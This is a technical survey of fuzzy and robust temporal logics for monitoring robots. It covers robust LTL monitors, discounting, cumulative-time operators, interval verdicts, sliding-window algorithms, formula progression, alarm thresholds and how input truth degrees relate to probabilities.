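Tabuada and Neider were mainly concerned with specifications of the form "if the environment behaves, the system behaves". In ordinary LTL, if anything blocks the corridor even for a second, the formula "if the corridor is always free, the robot is always on time" is true however late the robot is. In robust LTL, an implication has the top value only if its second part has at least the value of its first. If something blocks the corridor a finite number of times, the assumption has the value 0111, so the robot must still be on time from some point onwards for the implication to have the top value.

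Robust LTL has only five truth values because a formula built from "always" and "eventually" can't count. If p fails a few times and then holds forever, no such formula that ignores the order of events can distinguish one failure from a hundred. Robust LTL therefore handles brief violations quite differently from "almost always". For example, "always no collision" gets the value 0111 whether a robot hits one person or a thousand, provided it eventually stops hitting people.

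Mascle, Neider and colleagues (2021) built monitors for this logic in *From LTL to rLTL monitoring*. Each digit of the verdict is 0, 1 or "?", where "?" means that the observations so far don't determine it. Suppose a drone must always be stable but wobbles during take-off. An ordinary LTL monitor reports a violation, and its verdict can never change after that. The robust monitor moves from ???? to 0???, and then to 0??1 once the drone is stable. The middle digits stay "?" because no finite observation can show whether the drone will be stable from some point on, or infinitely often.

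They tested the monitors on 97 formulas from an earlier study by Bauer and others. For 43 of them (44.3%), an ordinary monitor can reach a state in which no further observation could settle the formula. The robust versions of all 97 are monitorable, meaning that this never happens, and 76 of the robust monitors have more distinct outputs than their ordinary counterparts. No robust monitor has more than eight states, and for the 54 formulas that both methods can monitor, the robust monitors are about 1.5 times the size of the ordinary ones.

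The increase from 54 monitorable formulas to 97 is less impressive than it sounds, because "monitorable" here only means that at least one digit can always still be settled. For "the robot docks infinitely often", the monitor detects that the robot has docked once, and its output never changes after that. Mascle and colleagues list just two possible outputs for each of the 43 formulas that ordinary monitoring could not handle. The other 33 monitors with extra outputs are a better sign of practical value, since they add detail to verdicts that an engineer could already obtain. Mascle and colleagues also construct a formula that is monitorable in ordinary LTL but not in robust LTL.

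### Discounting and time budgets

Delay can also reduce a score when there is no deadline. The discounted temporal logic of Almagor, Boker and Kupferman multiplies the value of a later event by a factor that shrinks towards 0 with each step. If the factor is 0.9 per step, docking is worth 0.81 after two steps and 0.35 after ten. Discounting lowers the score from the first step but never quite to 0, whereas "within" allows a grace period, after which the score falls fairly quickly to 0.

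Discounting suits "eventually" better than "always". If "always" means "not eventually not", a violation after k steps lowers its truth value by 0.9^k, so a collision after 22 steps leaves "always no collision" at 0.90. This might be reasonable for the football stream, where an interruption late in the match does less harm. It makes little sense for a collision, although a monitor that re-evaluates the formula at every step would at least give 0 at impact.

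*Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends signal temporal logic with an operator C, which requires a formula to hold for at least a given total time within an interval, with or without breaks. An engineer can use C to limit the total time in violation by setting a minimum for the time without one. For example, "too close for at most 2 seconds in any minute" becomes "not too close for at least 58 seconds in any minute".

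The crisp version of the operator counts the time steps at which the condition holds. If the required total is τ steps, the graded version takes the τ-th largest margin in the interval. Applied to truth degrees, this rule would be the same as min-max "almost always" with a penalty factor that stays at 1 until the allowed violations are used up and then drops to 0. For example, if a robot must be clear for nine readings out of ten, nine readings of 1 and one of 0 would score 1, but a second 0 would lower the score to 0.

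Over discrete time steps, ordinary signal temporal logic can express such totals by listing every permitted set of bad steps, although Chen and colleagues argue that it cannot. The list would be impractical, since one of their examples allows 16 bad steps out of 600,000, which would take about 10^79 cases.

A limit in seconds also stays the same when an engineer fits a faster sensor, but the penalty function for "almost always" counts readings, so the engineer would have to redesign it.

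### When the ignored moment is a collision

Forgiving violations can be dangerous in a safety monitor. In the first table of this section, the reading of 0 could be the moment when the robot hit someone, yet that run gets 0.9 for "almost always clear". Run B, in which the robot never came closer than 1.4 m, gets the same score under min-max and far lower scores under the other two semantics. An engineer who ranked control software by this score could choose the version that hits people.

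The usual reply is to keep hard limits crisp and soften only requirements about comfort or quality of service. Most published examples fit this division. Frigeri and colleagues write about appliances, meeting schedules and response times, and Pasquale and Spoletini write about video. None of these examples involves an instantaneous injury.

The way the two kinds of requirement are combined matters as much as the division itself. Suppose "no contact" is a crisp proposition, and both it and "clear" are 0 at one reading out of ten and 1 at the others. Then:

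- AG_9 (no contact and clear) = 0.9
- (G_9 no contact) and (AG_9 clear) = 0

Both formulas include the hard limit, but only the second enforces it. A reviewer therefore needs to check that no hard limit is inside a forgiving operator. Reporting the hard limits separately would be safer still, because a later "or", or an average over several requirements, couldn't then weaken them.

Chen and colleagues take an example from an existing engineering standard, IEEE 1547-2018, which governs small power sources such as solar panels connected to the grid. Such a source must never push the voltage above 2.0 times its normal peak. Lower overvoltages have time limits, which apply to any one-minute window:

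| Voltage, as a multiple of the normal peak | Total time allowed per minute |
|---|---|
| Above 2.0 | none |
| Above 1.7 | 1.6 ms |
| Above 1.4 | 3 ms |
| Above 1.3 | 16 ms |

These are safety limits, so the standard allows some unsafe moments, but it allows less time for deeper violations. It therefore takes account of how deep a violation is, which "almost always" discards when it ignores a moment. A robot could have similar limits, under which it must never come within 0.3 m of a person, may be within 0.5 m for at most a second in any minute, and may be within 1 m for at most ten seconds. These numbers are illustrative, and someone would have to derive the real ones from evidence about injuries.

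Time limits of this kind make most sense when harm builds up with exposure. Chen and colleagues' other main example is an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin automatically. Episodes of low blood sugar may each be brief but still too frequent. A collision does its harm immediately, so a per-minute allowance would not make it acceptable.

A crisp limit brings back the sharp threshold that fuzzy logic was meant to soften. A single faulty reading also violates the limit permanently, whereas "almost always" would ignore it. But "almost always" would also ignore a real impact, since both appear in the run as a single reading of 0. A more lenient formula cannot distinguish the two, but a second sensor, such as a contact switch in the bumper, can.

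Engineers should take the same care with deadlines. "Within" penalizes lateness gradually, which is harmless if a robot docks late, but if a gripper has trapped someone's hand, each step of delay may make the injury worse. If the deadline is set well before the point of serious harm, the gradual penalty gives useful warning that the margin is shrinking. If the deadline is already the last safe moment, the formula should use the ordinary bounded "eventually", with a crisp proposition for the release.

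## What can a monitor conclude while the system is still running?

A score computed after a run ends comes too late to stop the robot. While the robot is moving, the monitor has data for only a prefix of the run, and different continuations of that prefix can give the same formula very different degrees of truth. The monitor can still work out which degrees remain possible.

### Safety for degrees of truth

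In ordinary LTL, every violation of a safety property shows up in some finite prefix. Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç (2023), in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, extend this idea to properties with numerical values. They consider claims of the form "the value of this run is at least v", and call a property safe if some finite prefix refutes every such claim that is false. For truth degrees, φ is safe if:

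for every run σ and every v with φ(σ) < v, some prefix s of σ satisfies sup φ(sρ) < v,

where the supremum (the least upper bound) covers all continuations ρ. If the only values are 0 and 1, this is the ordinary definition of safety.

"G clear" is safe under every t-norm. Suppose its degree on a run is below v. That degree is the limit of the values of "G_t clear", which never rise as t grows, so "G_t clear" is already below v for some t. Its value depends only on the first t + 1 states, so it is the same for every run that starts with those states, and the degree of "G clear" on such a run can't be higher than it. The supremum of "G clear" over all continuations of those states is therefore at most "G_t clear", which is below v.

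The same proof works for G φ whenever the degree of φ at each moment depends on a fixed number of later states. Henzinger and colleagues prove a more general result, that a property is safe exactly when its value is the infimum (the greatest lower bound) of values computed from the prefixes. They assume a finite set of possible observations, but the proof for G holds without this assumption.

"F docked" meets co-safety, the dual of safety, which means that whenever its degree is above v, some prefix already guarantees this. The proof is the one for G with the inequalities reversed, since the values of "F_t docked" never fall. "F docked" is not safe, because even on a run where the robot never docks, no prefix rules out a degree of 1.

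*Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) shows that when all values lie on one ordered scale, a property is safe in this sense exactly when, for every pass mark v, the runs with a value of at least v form an ordinary safety property. Requiring "always clear" to have degree 0.7 or more is therefore an ordinary safety requirement, whichever t-norm computes the degree.

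### Interval verdicts

A monitor can report the lowest and highest degrees that a formula could still have. After the delivery robot's readings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the highest possible degree of "G clear" is the t-norm of those three readings, which it keeps if every later reading is 1. The lowest is 0, which results if any later reading is 0. For "F clear", the lowest possible degree is the t-conorm of the three readings, which it keeps if every later reading is 0, and the highest is 1, which results if any later reading is 1.

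| Possible degrees | Min-max | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| G clear, after 0.9 | 0 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.9 |
| after 0.9, 0.8 | 0 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.72 | 0 to 0.7 |
| after 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 | 0 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.684 | 0 to 0.65 |
| F clear, after 0.9 | 0.9 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 |
| after 0.9, 0.8 | 0.9 to 1 | 0.98 to 1 | 1 |
| after 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 | 0.95 to 1 | 0.999 to 1 | 1 |

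With a pass mark of 0.7, a monitor can refute "G clear" at the third reading under product and Łukasiewicz semantics, but not yet under min-max. It can never confirm "G clear", because the next reading might be 0. It can confirm the time-limited version, "G_9 clear", but only at the tenth reading. After three readings, "G_9 clear" has the same intervals as "G clear", and the lower end stays at 0 until the tenth reading settles the degree. A monitor can confirm "F_9 clear" early, but can refute it only at the tenth reading.

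Physical limits can raise the lower end of the range. If the robot is 1.45 m from a person and the gap can't shrink by more than 20 cm between readings, the next reading will be at least 1.25 m, so its degree will be at least 0.75. That may be enough to confirm "G_9 clear" after nine of the ten readings.

For compound formulas, the monitor computes intervals starting with the innermost subformulas. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) introduced this method for the signed margins of signal temporal logic, and it also works for truth degrees. An atomic proposition that the monitor has already observed gets an interval of zero width, and one that is still in the future gets [0, 1]. Every t-norm and t-conorm is monotone, so the monitor combines the lower ends with each other and the upper ends with each other. "Not" turns [l, u] into [1 −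 u, 1 − l].

The computed interval always contains the true degree. Deshmukh and colleagues state that their recursion gives the exact range for every formula, but the interval can be too wide when a proposition occurs twice, because the recursion treats the two occurrences as if they could vary separately. For example, it gives "clear or not clear" at a future moment the interval from 0 to 1, although the min-max degree of that formula can't be below 0.5.

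The convention for finite runs, which gives "always" the value 1 and "eventually" the value 0 beyond the last state, produces the upper end of the interval for "G clear" and the lower end for "F docked". For a formula that nests one operator in the other, it combines an optimistic assumption about "always" with a pessimistic one about "eventually", so the result is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

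As a run gets longer, an interval can only shrink or stay the same, so it can miss later changes in the system's behavior. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vehicle that must keep its speed below 10. The vehicle first exceeds the limit at time 20, and the upper bound on its margin falls to −5 by time 30 and stays there. The monitor therefore doesn't show that the vehicle is back under the limit by time 35, or that it breaks the limit again between times 40 and 45.

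Min-max truth degrees have the same problem. Under product semantics, a second lapse lowers the degree of "always clear" further, unless it is already 0, but the degree doesn't show the recovery under any semantics. Some researchers restart the monitor after each violation. Zhang and colleagues instead report whether the current moment contributes to a violation, and how far it is from doing so. For a robot, the simplest solution is to show the degree over a recent window next to the degree for the whole run.

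### Requirements that never get a verdict

For the docking rule, "G (battery low → F docked)", the interval of possible truth values is 0 to 1 whatever has happened so far. The value will be 1 if the robot docks fully at the next moment, which fulfils every earlier duty to dock, and its battery then stays charged forever. It will be 0 if the battery becomes fully low at some later moment and the robot stays away from the dock from then on. A monitor therefore can't confirm or rule out that the run will meet a pass mark between 0 and 1, even if the battery has been low for a week.

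Henzinger and colleagues prove that every quantitative property is the minimum of a safety property and a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider had proved the same for ordinary true-or-false properties, with intersection in place of the minimum. The value of the safety part on a run is the limit of the upper bounds that a perfect monitor would report as the run continues. For the docking rule, this limit is 1 on every run, so the safety part contains no information.

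Current tools avoid formulas without time limits. *MSTLO* (Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring library for signal temporal logic that accepts only operators with time limits, because without them the interval a monitor reports is uninformative for a large class of formulas. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) covers a richer language that can also quantify over times and values. It too finds that formulas depending on an unbounded future cannot, in general, be monitored efficiently online, and it identifies a fragment of the language for efficient online monitoring.

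If "eventually" has a time limit, a monitor can lower the upper end for the docking rule while the system is still running, even if "always" has no limit. Consider "G (battery low → F_5 docked)" under min-max semantics. Suppose the battery is low to degree 0.8 at moment 0 and fully charged afterwards, and the robot is docked to degree 0.3 at moments 2 and 3 and to degree 0 at all others. Through moment 4 the upper end is 1, because the robot could still dock fully in time. Once the deadline passes at moment 5, "F_5 docked" has the value 0.3 at moment 0. The implication is then max(0.2, 0.3) = 0.3, so the whole formula can no longer exceed 0.3.

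Thomsen and colleagues suggest that a large enough limit is adequate in practice. But the limit also determines how long a complete failure to dock can go unreported, so it must be shorter than the time the battery takes to run flat.

Many tools evaluate such a rule by looking backwards. *RTAMT* (2020), a paper on another monitoring library, describes this procedure, called pastification. The monitor delays its verdict on each moment until the formula's horizon has passed, and rewrites the formula to refer to the past. The docking rule becomes "if the battery was low five steps ago, the robot has been docked at some point since then". *RTAMT* (2025) recommends past operators for monitoring because they need only readings the monitor already has.

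Postponing a verdict can delay an alarm unnecessarily. If the first of ten readings is 0, a monitor that postpones its verdict on "G_9 clear" waits for the other nine, while an interval monitor reports a degree of 0 at once. But intervals take more computation when the monitor evaluates the formula from every moment, because a new reading can change the interval for every starting point whose window has not ended. In MSTLO, the time per reading for a bounded "always" grows in proportion to the length of the bound with intervals, but doesn't depend on it with postponed verdicts. For one nested formula, using intervals raised the time from 0.3 to 469 microseconds per reading.

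A monitor can reach a verdict without a time limit if it makes assumptions about the system. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) assumes that the system is a finite Markov chain, which moves between finitely many states with fixed probabilities that the monitor doesn't know. The monitor builds a model from the observed run, works out whether the formula has probability 0 or 1 in that model, and reports "false" or "true" with a level of confidence. This works for any LTL formula, including the crisp docking rule, because a finite chain eventually settles into a set of states that it keeps revisiting, so a long observation gives evidence about the rest of the run. The confidence measures the evidence for the verdict and is not a degree of truth, since the formula stays crisp. The assumption of fixed probabilities doesn't hold for a robot whose wheels are wearing out.

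### Running totals

For "G clear", the monitor needs to store only one number, A, which starts at 1. Each new reading x replaces A with A ⊗ x. For "F clear", the stored number B starts at 0, and each reading replaces it with B ⊕ x. Each update takes one operation, and the memory needed stays the same however long the run lasts.

The 2012 definition of Frigeri and colleagues scores "φ until ψ" by the best single moment for ψ to take over from φ. To compute this score, the monitor stores two numbers. M starts at 1 and is the t-norm of all the earlier degrees of φ. U starts at 0 and is the best score so far. If the current degrees of φ and ψ are x and y, the monitor first replaces U with max(U, M ⊗ y) and then replaces M with M ⊗ x.

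The two numbers have to stay separate. The recurrence that Deshmukh and colleagues print for "until" includes the degree of ψ in M, so one early moment when ψ is false keeps the result low forever. Their algorithm for the general case does not have this mistake.

Under product semantics, a monitor can bound the degree of "until" while the system is still running, even though the value at each moment depends on the value at the next. If z is the unknown value at the next moment, the value now is y + x(1 − y)z, which is linear in z. Substituting one linear expression into another gives a third, so the monitor can store the whole history as A + Bz. It starts with A = 0 and B = 1, and for each new state it adds By to A, then multiplies B by x(1 − y). Since z lies between 0 and 1, the possible degrees run from A to A + B.

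In the earlier example of "slow U clear", "slow" has degrees 0.5, 1 and 1, and "clear" has degrees 0, 0.9 and 0.9. The interval is 0 to 0.5 after the first state, 0.45 to 0.5 after the second and 0.495 to 0.5 after the third. After three states, the possible degrees differ by at most 0.005, even though "until" has no time limit. If the run ends there, z is 0 and the degree is 0.495, as before.

### Sliding windows

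A window such as "the last 60 readings" also requires the monitor to remove old readings, and the best way to do this depends on the t-norm.

Under Łukasiewicz semantics, the monitor keeps a running sum of the shortfalls, adding each new one and subtracting each one that leaves the window. It must cap the sum at 1 only when it reports the degree. If it capped the stored sum after shortfalls of 0.8 and 0.7, removing the 0.8 would leave 0.2 instead of 0.7.

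The same approach works for the product, using division, except that the monitor cannot divide out a reading of 0. It can count the zeros separately and multiply only the other readings, but rounding errors build up over a long run.

Under min-max, the monitor can't update its result by subtracting the reading that leaves the window. If that reading was the lowest, the monitor can't tell from the stored minimum which reading is now the lowest. *Streaming Maximum-Minimum Filter Using No More than Three Comparisons per Element* solves this with Lemire's algorithm, which keeps a short queue of candidates. To find the minimum, the monitor deletes each older reading that is at least as high as the new one, because the new one will stay in the window longer. After 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the queue contains 0.8 and 0.95, and the lowest reading is always at the front. The paper's version also tracks the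 maximum, and needs at most three comparisons per reading for both.

The Two-Stacks method, described in *In-Order Sliding-Window Aggregation in Worst-Case Constant Time* (Tangwongsan, Hirzel and Schneider, 2020), works for every t-norm because it needs only associativity. The monitor divides the window into an older and a newer part. It stores one running total for the newer part. For the older part, it stores a total from each reading to the end of that part, so it can remove the oldest reading by moving to the next stored total.

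If the older part of the window holds 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the stored products are 0.684, 0.76 and 0.95. When the 0.9 leaves, the product for that part becomes 0.76. If the new reading is 0.6, the degree for the window is 0.76 × 0.6 = 0.456. This method doesn't use division, so zeros cause no difficulty.

When the older part is empty, the monitor turns the newer part into the older one and computes all its totals at once. On average this still takes a constant number of operations per reading, but one reading in each cycle takes much longer than the others. That delay is a drawback for a monitor that may have to trigger a brake. Tangwongsan and colleagues' own algorithm, DABA, spreads out the work so that each reading takes at most a constant number of operations, and a later variant stores only n + 2 partial results for a window of n readings. Both methods require readings to arrive in order.

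### Formula progression

Lamine and Kabanza's robot monitor of 2000 uses formula progression, which works for any nesting of operators. After each state, the monitor rewrites the formula into one about the rest of the run. In the rules below, φ* is the result of progressing φ through the current state.

| Formula | After the current state |
|---|---|
| atomic proposition p | the degree of p in that state |
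| not φ | not φ* |
| φ and ψ | φ* ⊗ ψ* |
| φ or ψ | φ* ⊕ ψ* |
| X φ | φ |
| G φ | φ* ⊗ G φ |
| F φ | φ* ⊕ F φ |

"G clear" becomes 0.9 ⊗ G clear after the first reading. After the third, it is 0.9 ⊗ 0.8 ⊗ 0.95 ⊗ G clear, which is 0.684 ⊗ G clear under product semantics. Replacing the remaining "G clear" with the interval from 0 to 1 gives the interval verdict, which is from 0 to 0.684.

The degree of φ at any moment of an infinite run equals the degree of φ* at the next moment. This is the correctness theorem for progression, and its proof is by induction on the structure of the formula. An atomic proposition becomes a constant equal to its degree at the current moment, and "next" is correct by definition. The connectives preserve the equality because they combine equal degrees on both sides. For G and F, the theorem is the one-step recursion, which holds for the unbounded operators if the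 t-norm and t-conorm are continuous. Lamine and Kabanza's logic has only the min-max operations, but the same proof works for the product and Łukasiewicz operations.

Nested formulas can grow at every step. After the first state, the docking rule "G (battery low → F docked)" becomes

(c ⊕ F docked) ⊗ G (battery low → F docked),

where c is the degree of "not low, or docked" in that state. The next state adds another bracket of the same kind. In ordinary LTL, c is always 0 or 1. A bracket with c = 1 is true and disappears, and all brackets with c = 0 are copies of "F docked", which merge into one. With truth degrees, the brackets contain different constants, so these simplifications rarely apply.

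Under min-max semantics, distributivity merges the brackets anyway, because "(c or F docked) and (d or F docked)" equals "min(c, d) or F docked". Deshmukh and colleagues derive an equivalent rule that stores a single number T. Each new state replaces it with

max(docked, min(not low, T)),

with T starting at 1. For the earlier three-moment example, in which a was 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2 and b was 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, T is 0.2, then 0.3 and finally 0.7, the degree computed before. T is the degree of the prefix treated as a finished run. It says nothing about the future, where the interval is still 0 to 1. For "G F docked", the corresponding rule simply returns the current degree of "docked".

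Under the other two semantics, product and Łukasiewicz, the monitor has to store more than one number. Suppose one robot's battery has been low once, to degree 0.36, and another's has been low twice, to degree 0.2 each time. Neither robot has docked, and under product semantics the docking rule has degree 0.64 for both prefixes. If both robots now dock to degree 0.5 with charged batteries, the degree rises to 0.82 for the first and 0.81 for the second. The monitor therefore has to store each unfulfilled duty separately. Under Łukasiewicz semantics, one low battery of degree 0.4 and two of degree 0.2 both give the rule degree 0.6, but docking to degree 0.2 raises it to 0.8 in the first case and 1 in the second.

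The list of duties empties whenever the robot docks fully. A time limit on "eventually" also keeps the list short, because the monitor drops each duty when its deadline passes.

### Dropping what is nearly true

Lamine and Kabanza's monitor limits the growth by treating a part of an "and" as fully true if its degree of truth is above a threshold N. The monitor then drops that part, as it would drop a true part in ordinary LTL.

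Under min-max semantics, the shortcut of ignoring readings above a threshold N changes the degree of a plain "always" by at most 1 − N, however long the run is. Suppose N is 0.95. If any reading is at or below 0.95, the monitor keeps it, and the minimum of the readings it keeps is the true minimum. If every reading is above 0.95, the monitor reports 1, and the true degree is at most 0.05 lower.

Under product semantics, the errors from dropping readings compound. A robot that stays 1.46 m from the nearest person has a degree of 0.96 at every reading, so the monitor drops every reading and reports 1. After 100 readings, the true degree is 0.017. Dropping n readings can cause an error of up to 1 − Nⁿ. Under Łukasiewicz semantics, the error can reach n(1 − N), capped at 1, and the same robot's true degree is 0 after 25 readings. To keep the product error below 0.05 over 1,000 readings, N would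 have to be about 0.99995, and the monitor would then drop almost nothing.

The error is also dangerous because the monitor overstates how clear the robot has been. An alarm on "not G clear" has the same problem, because that formula's degree comes out too low. There is little reason to use the shortcut for these rules, since a running total computes "G clear" exactly with one operation per reading, and under min-max the single number T handles the docking rule. The shortcut is useful only for more deeply nested formulas, and of the three semantics, only min-max keeps the shortcut's error small.

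### Recorded runs

Recorded runs are easier to evaluate because the monitor can work backwards from the last state, using one-step recursions such as the one Andreoni and colleagues use for "until". If no operator has a time limit, the number of operations is proportional to the length of the run multiplied by the number of operators in the formula. For operators with time limits, the monitor can use the sliding-window methods.

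A monitor that works backwards also doesn't need a list of duties. Under any of the three semantics, it stores only two numbers for the docking rule, one for "F docked" and one for the whole formula, because when it reaches a point where the battery was low, it has already computed how well the robot docked afterwards.

Using this method online by restarting it after every reading would be wasteful. At ten readings a second, an hour has 36,000 readings, and repeating the calculation for every prefix would take about 648 million steps per operator.

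For some properties, a monitor can stop early with a known maximum error. Henzinger and colleagues show that if a property is both safe and co-safe, a monitor with finitely many states can approximate it to any accuracy, again assuming finitely many possible observations. Their example is discounted safety, in which a violation after k steps gives the value 1 − 2^(−k). After ten steps without a violation, the final value must be within 0.001 of 1, so the monitor can stop. "G clear" is not co-safe. Even after a perfect start, its interval is still 0 to 1, so a monitor that stopped early could miss a collision.

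### Where to set the alarm

The usual rule for deciding when to stop the robot is to raise an alarm when the upper end of the interval for "always clear" falls below a threshold. A higher threshold catches more of the dangerous approaches but causes more false alarms, and people who see many false alarms tend to ignore or disable the monitor.

A threshold of 0.5 has no special significance for danger. It is the degree at which "clear" and "not clear" are equally true, because negation is defined as 1 − x. The distance it corresponds to depends on the slope the designer chooses. On the slope used so far, that distance is 1 m, but it would be 0.8 m if "clear" rose from 0 at 0.3 m to 1 at 1.3 m. A degree of 0.5 also does not mean that the probability of a collision is 50%.

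The meaning of a threshold also depends on the semantics. If the monitor multiplies the readings together and sounds an alarm when the product falls below 0.5, a steady 0.99 sets off the alarm at the 69th reading. With a fixed threshold, the same lapse can also set off an alarm late in a run but not early. A first reading of 0.6 does not set one off, but a single reading of 0.9 after 60 readings of 0.99 does. A monitor that uses the product therefore needs a window of fixed length or a threshold that changes with time.

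For a hazard such as a collision, the robot's stopping distance is a better starting point. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot must never come within 0.7 m of a person, approaches at up to 1 m per second, and can take half a second to stop after a reading. It could travel 0.5 m in that time, so the alarm has to sound at 1.2 m, where "clear" has degree 0.7. A person walking towards the robot would increase the necessary distance, as would sensor noise.

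Recorded runs can show how many false alarms a threshold would cause. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses them to set an alarm threshold for a detector that watches robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. The threshold applies to a failure score between 0 and 1, and it varies over time because the scores naturally change during a task. It is set by conformal prediction from a collection of successful runs, which guarantees that a new successful run has at most a chosen probability of causing a false alarm. The guarantee holds only if the new run is exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means that it comes from the same conditions.

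A simpler version suits "always clear". Suppose an engineer has 99 runs in which nothing went wrong and sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest final degree among them. If the next good run is exchangeable with these, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so the probability that it ends below the threshold is at most 5%. The running degree never rises, so a run that drops below the threshold at any point also ends below it. The probability that a good run drops below the threshold at any point is therefore also at most 5%.

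This guarantee doesn't limit missed violations, because the engineer used only good runs to set the threshold. If the fifth-lowest degree is 0.4, the alarm sounds at 0.9 m, but it must sound at 1.2 m to leave the robot room to stop. No threshold then satisfies both conditions, so the engineer has to accept more false alarms or slow the robot down to shorten its stopping distance.

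## Where do the input degrees come from, and are they probabilities?

An alarm that sounds when the degree of "clear" drops below 0.7 protects people only if the degree falls that low when the robot gets too near them. Fuzzy LTL does not check this, because it takes the degree of every atomic proposition as given. These degrees usually come from a curve over a measurement, the output of a neural network, or an average of recent readings.

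### Curves over a measurement

The slope that turns the robot's distance into a degree of "clear" is a membership function, which maps a measured quantity to a truth degree. The designer usually draws it. Some quantities depend on what people perceive. Frigeri and colleagues give the availability of household appliances as an example, and they mention earlier work by Liu and others that used membership functions to elicit requirements that depend on perception. For a robot, a survey of passers-by would produce a curve for comfort, but a curve for danger would have to come from stopping distances and injury data. The two curves could look quite different.

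The shape of the curve matters as well as its ends. Suppose the designer replaces the straight slope with a smooth S-shaped curve with the same ends and midpoint. If x is the old degree, the new one is 3x² − 2x³, so 0.9 becomes 0.972 and 0.4 becomes 0.352. The table shows the results of both curves for the earlier runs A (one approach to 0.9 m, otherwise fully clear) and B (a steady 1.4 m).

| G_9 clear | Min-max | Product | Łukasiewicz |
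|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, straight slope | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Run B, straight slope | 0.9 | 0.349 | 0 |
| Run A, S-curve | 0.352 | 0.352 | 0.352 |
| Run B, S-curve | 0.972 | 0.753 | 0.72 |

Under product and Łukasiewicz semantics, the new curve reverses the ranking of the two runs, although the robot behaved the same way. Min-max ranks B first with either curve, because the minimum depends only on which reading is lowest. That guarantee no longer holds when a formula mixes propositions. "Clear and slow" compares a degree of clearance with a degree of slowness, so the designer has to make sure that 0.6 on one curve is about as serious as 0.6 on the other.

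### Scores from a neural network

Many propositions have no simple measurement to draw a curve over. Andreoni and colleagues use a neural network that gives each image a number between 0 and 1 for every class, and pass these numbers to the temporal formula as truth degrees. The numbers depend on the training data, the network's design and the training objective, and the person who writes the formula may have had no say in any of these.

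Andreoni and colleagues give an example using their factory rule, "do not package until inspection has been completed". A poor network misreads some images in a sequence that breaks the rule, so the logic evaluates the rule as satisfied. During training, the sequence is labelled as breaking the rule, and the training algorithm uses the mismatch to correct the network, but a monitor in a working factory has no such label.

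Suppose a network was trained on few images of people in dark clothing, and it gives "clear" a score of 0.99 at ten readings while such a person stands half a metre from the robot. "G_9 clear" is then 0.99 under min-max, 0.904 under product and 0.9 under Łukasiewicz. The correct degree is 0, and no t-norm can recover it from these inputs. Adding a sensor that fails for different reasons, such as a laser scanner, at least lets the monitor report when the two disagree.

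The last step of the network can also distort the scores. Many classifiers end with a softmax, which forces the scores for all classes to add up to 1. That makes sense if each image shows exactly one class. Donadello and colleagues describe a moment on their assembly line when the robot holds a piece to degree 0.9, the person helps to hold it to degree 0.2, and the person applies glue to degree 0.8. Scaled to add up to 1, these degrees would be about 0.47, 0.11 and 0.42. The degree of "the robot holds and the person glues" would fall from 0.8 to 0.42 under min-max. If nobody then carried out the quality check, the rule requiring it would have degree 0.58 at that moment instead of 0.2, so the softmax would make the violation look much less severe.

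### Averages of recent readings

Sensors produce occasional false readings, and a min-max "always" never recovers from one. Lamine and Kabanza smoothed the readings in their robot monitor with an ordered weighted average. The monitor sorts the latest readings from highest to lowest, multiplies each by the weight for its place in that order, and adds up the results. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. In their example, the readings are 1, 1, 1 and 0 and the weights are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0:

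0 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1.

The highest and lowest readings drop out, so the single 0 has no effect. Putting all the weight on the last place instead gives the minimum, putting it all on the first gives the maximum, and equal weights give the mean, which is 0.75 here.

If the 0 was a glitch, 1 is the right answer. But if a person stepped in front of the robot for one reading, the filter has discarded a real hazard. The 0 is the lowest reading in every window that contains it, so it never reaches the formula, and "G clear" stays at 1 even if the robot hit the person. "Almost always" would also have ignored that reading, but it applies a penalty, and anyone who reads the formula can see that it is forgiving. A filter applied before the formula is harder to notice, so a reviewer who checks that hard limits stay outside forgiving operators should check the filters too.

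The filter also delays the alarm. Suppose the robot approaches someone at 1 m per second and takes ten readings a second, so "clear" falls by 0.1 per reading. If the current degree is x, the last four readings are x + 0.3, x + 0.2, x + 0.1 and x, and the filter reports the mean of the middle two, x + 0.15. An alarm set for 1.2 m would sound at about 1.05 m. Putting all the weight on the second-lowest reading still removes a single false 0, and the alarm would sound at about 1.1 m. An engineer who tunes the weights by trial, as Lamine and Kabanza did, should calculate this delay first and raise the threshold to compensate.

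### Ten moments, each safe with probability 0.9

So far, a degree of 0.9 for "clear" has meant a known distance of 1.4 m. A network's 0.9 looks more like a probability, but the result of "always" is not necessarily one. Suppose that "safe" is crisp and that the robot has an independent 0.9 probability of being safe at each of ten moments. The probability that it is safe at all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349.

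Without independence, the ten individual probabilities do not determine the probability that all ten moments are safe. If the moments are always either all safe or all unsafe, that probability is 0.9. If exactly one of the ten moments is unsafe, and each is equally likely to be that one, each moment is still safe with probability 0.9, but the probability that all ten are safe is 0.

No arrangement can go outside these limits. "All safe" cannot be more probable than the least probable of its parts, so the minimum is an upper limit. The probability that at least one moment is unsafe is at most the sum of the separate probabilities of being unsafe. The probability that all are safe is therefore at least 1 minus that sum, or 0 if the sum exceeds 1, which is the closed form of the Łukasiewicz "always". Mathematicians call the two limits the Fréchet bounds. For "at least one", they come from the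 corresponding t-conorms:

| Ten moments | Lower limit | Independent | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safe, each with probability 0.9 | 0 (Łukasiewicz) | 0.349 (product) | 0.9 (min-max) |
| At least one docked, each with probability 0.1 | 0.1 (min-max) | 0.651 (product) | 1 (Łukasiewicz) |

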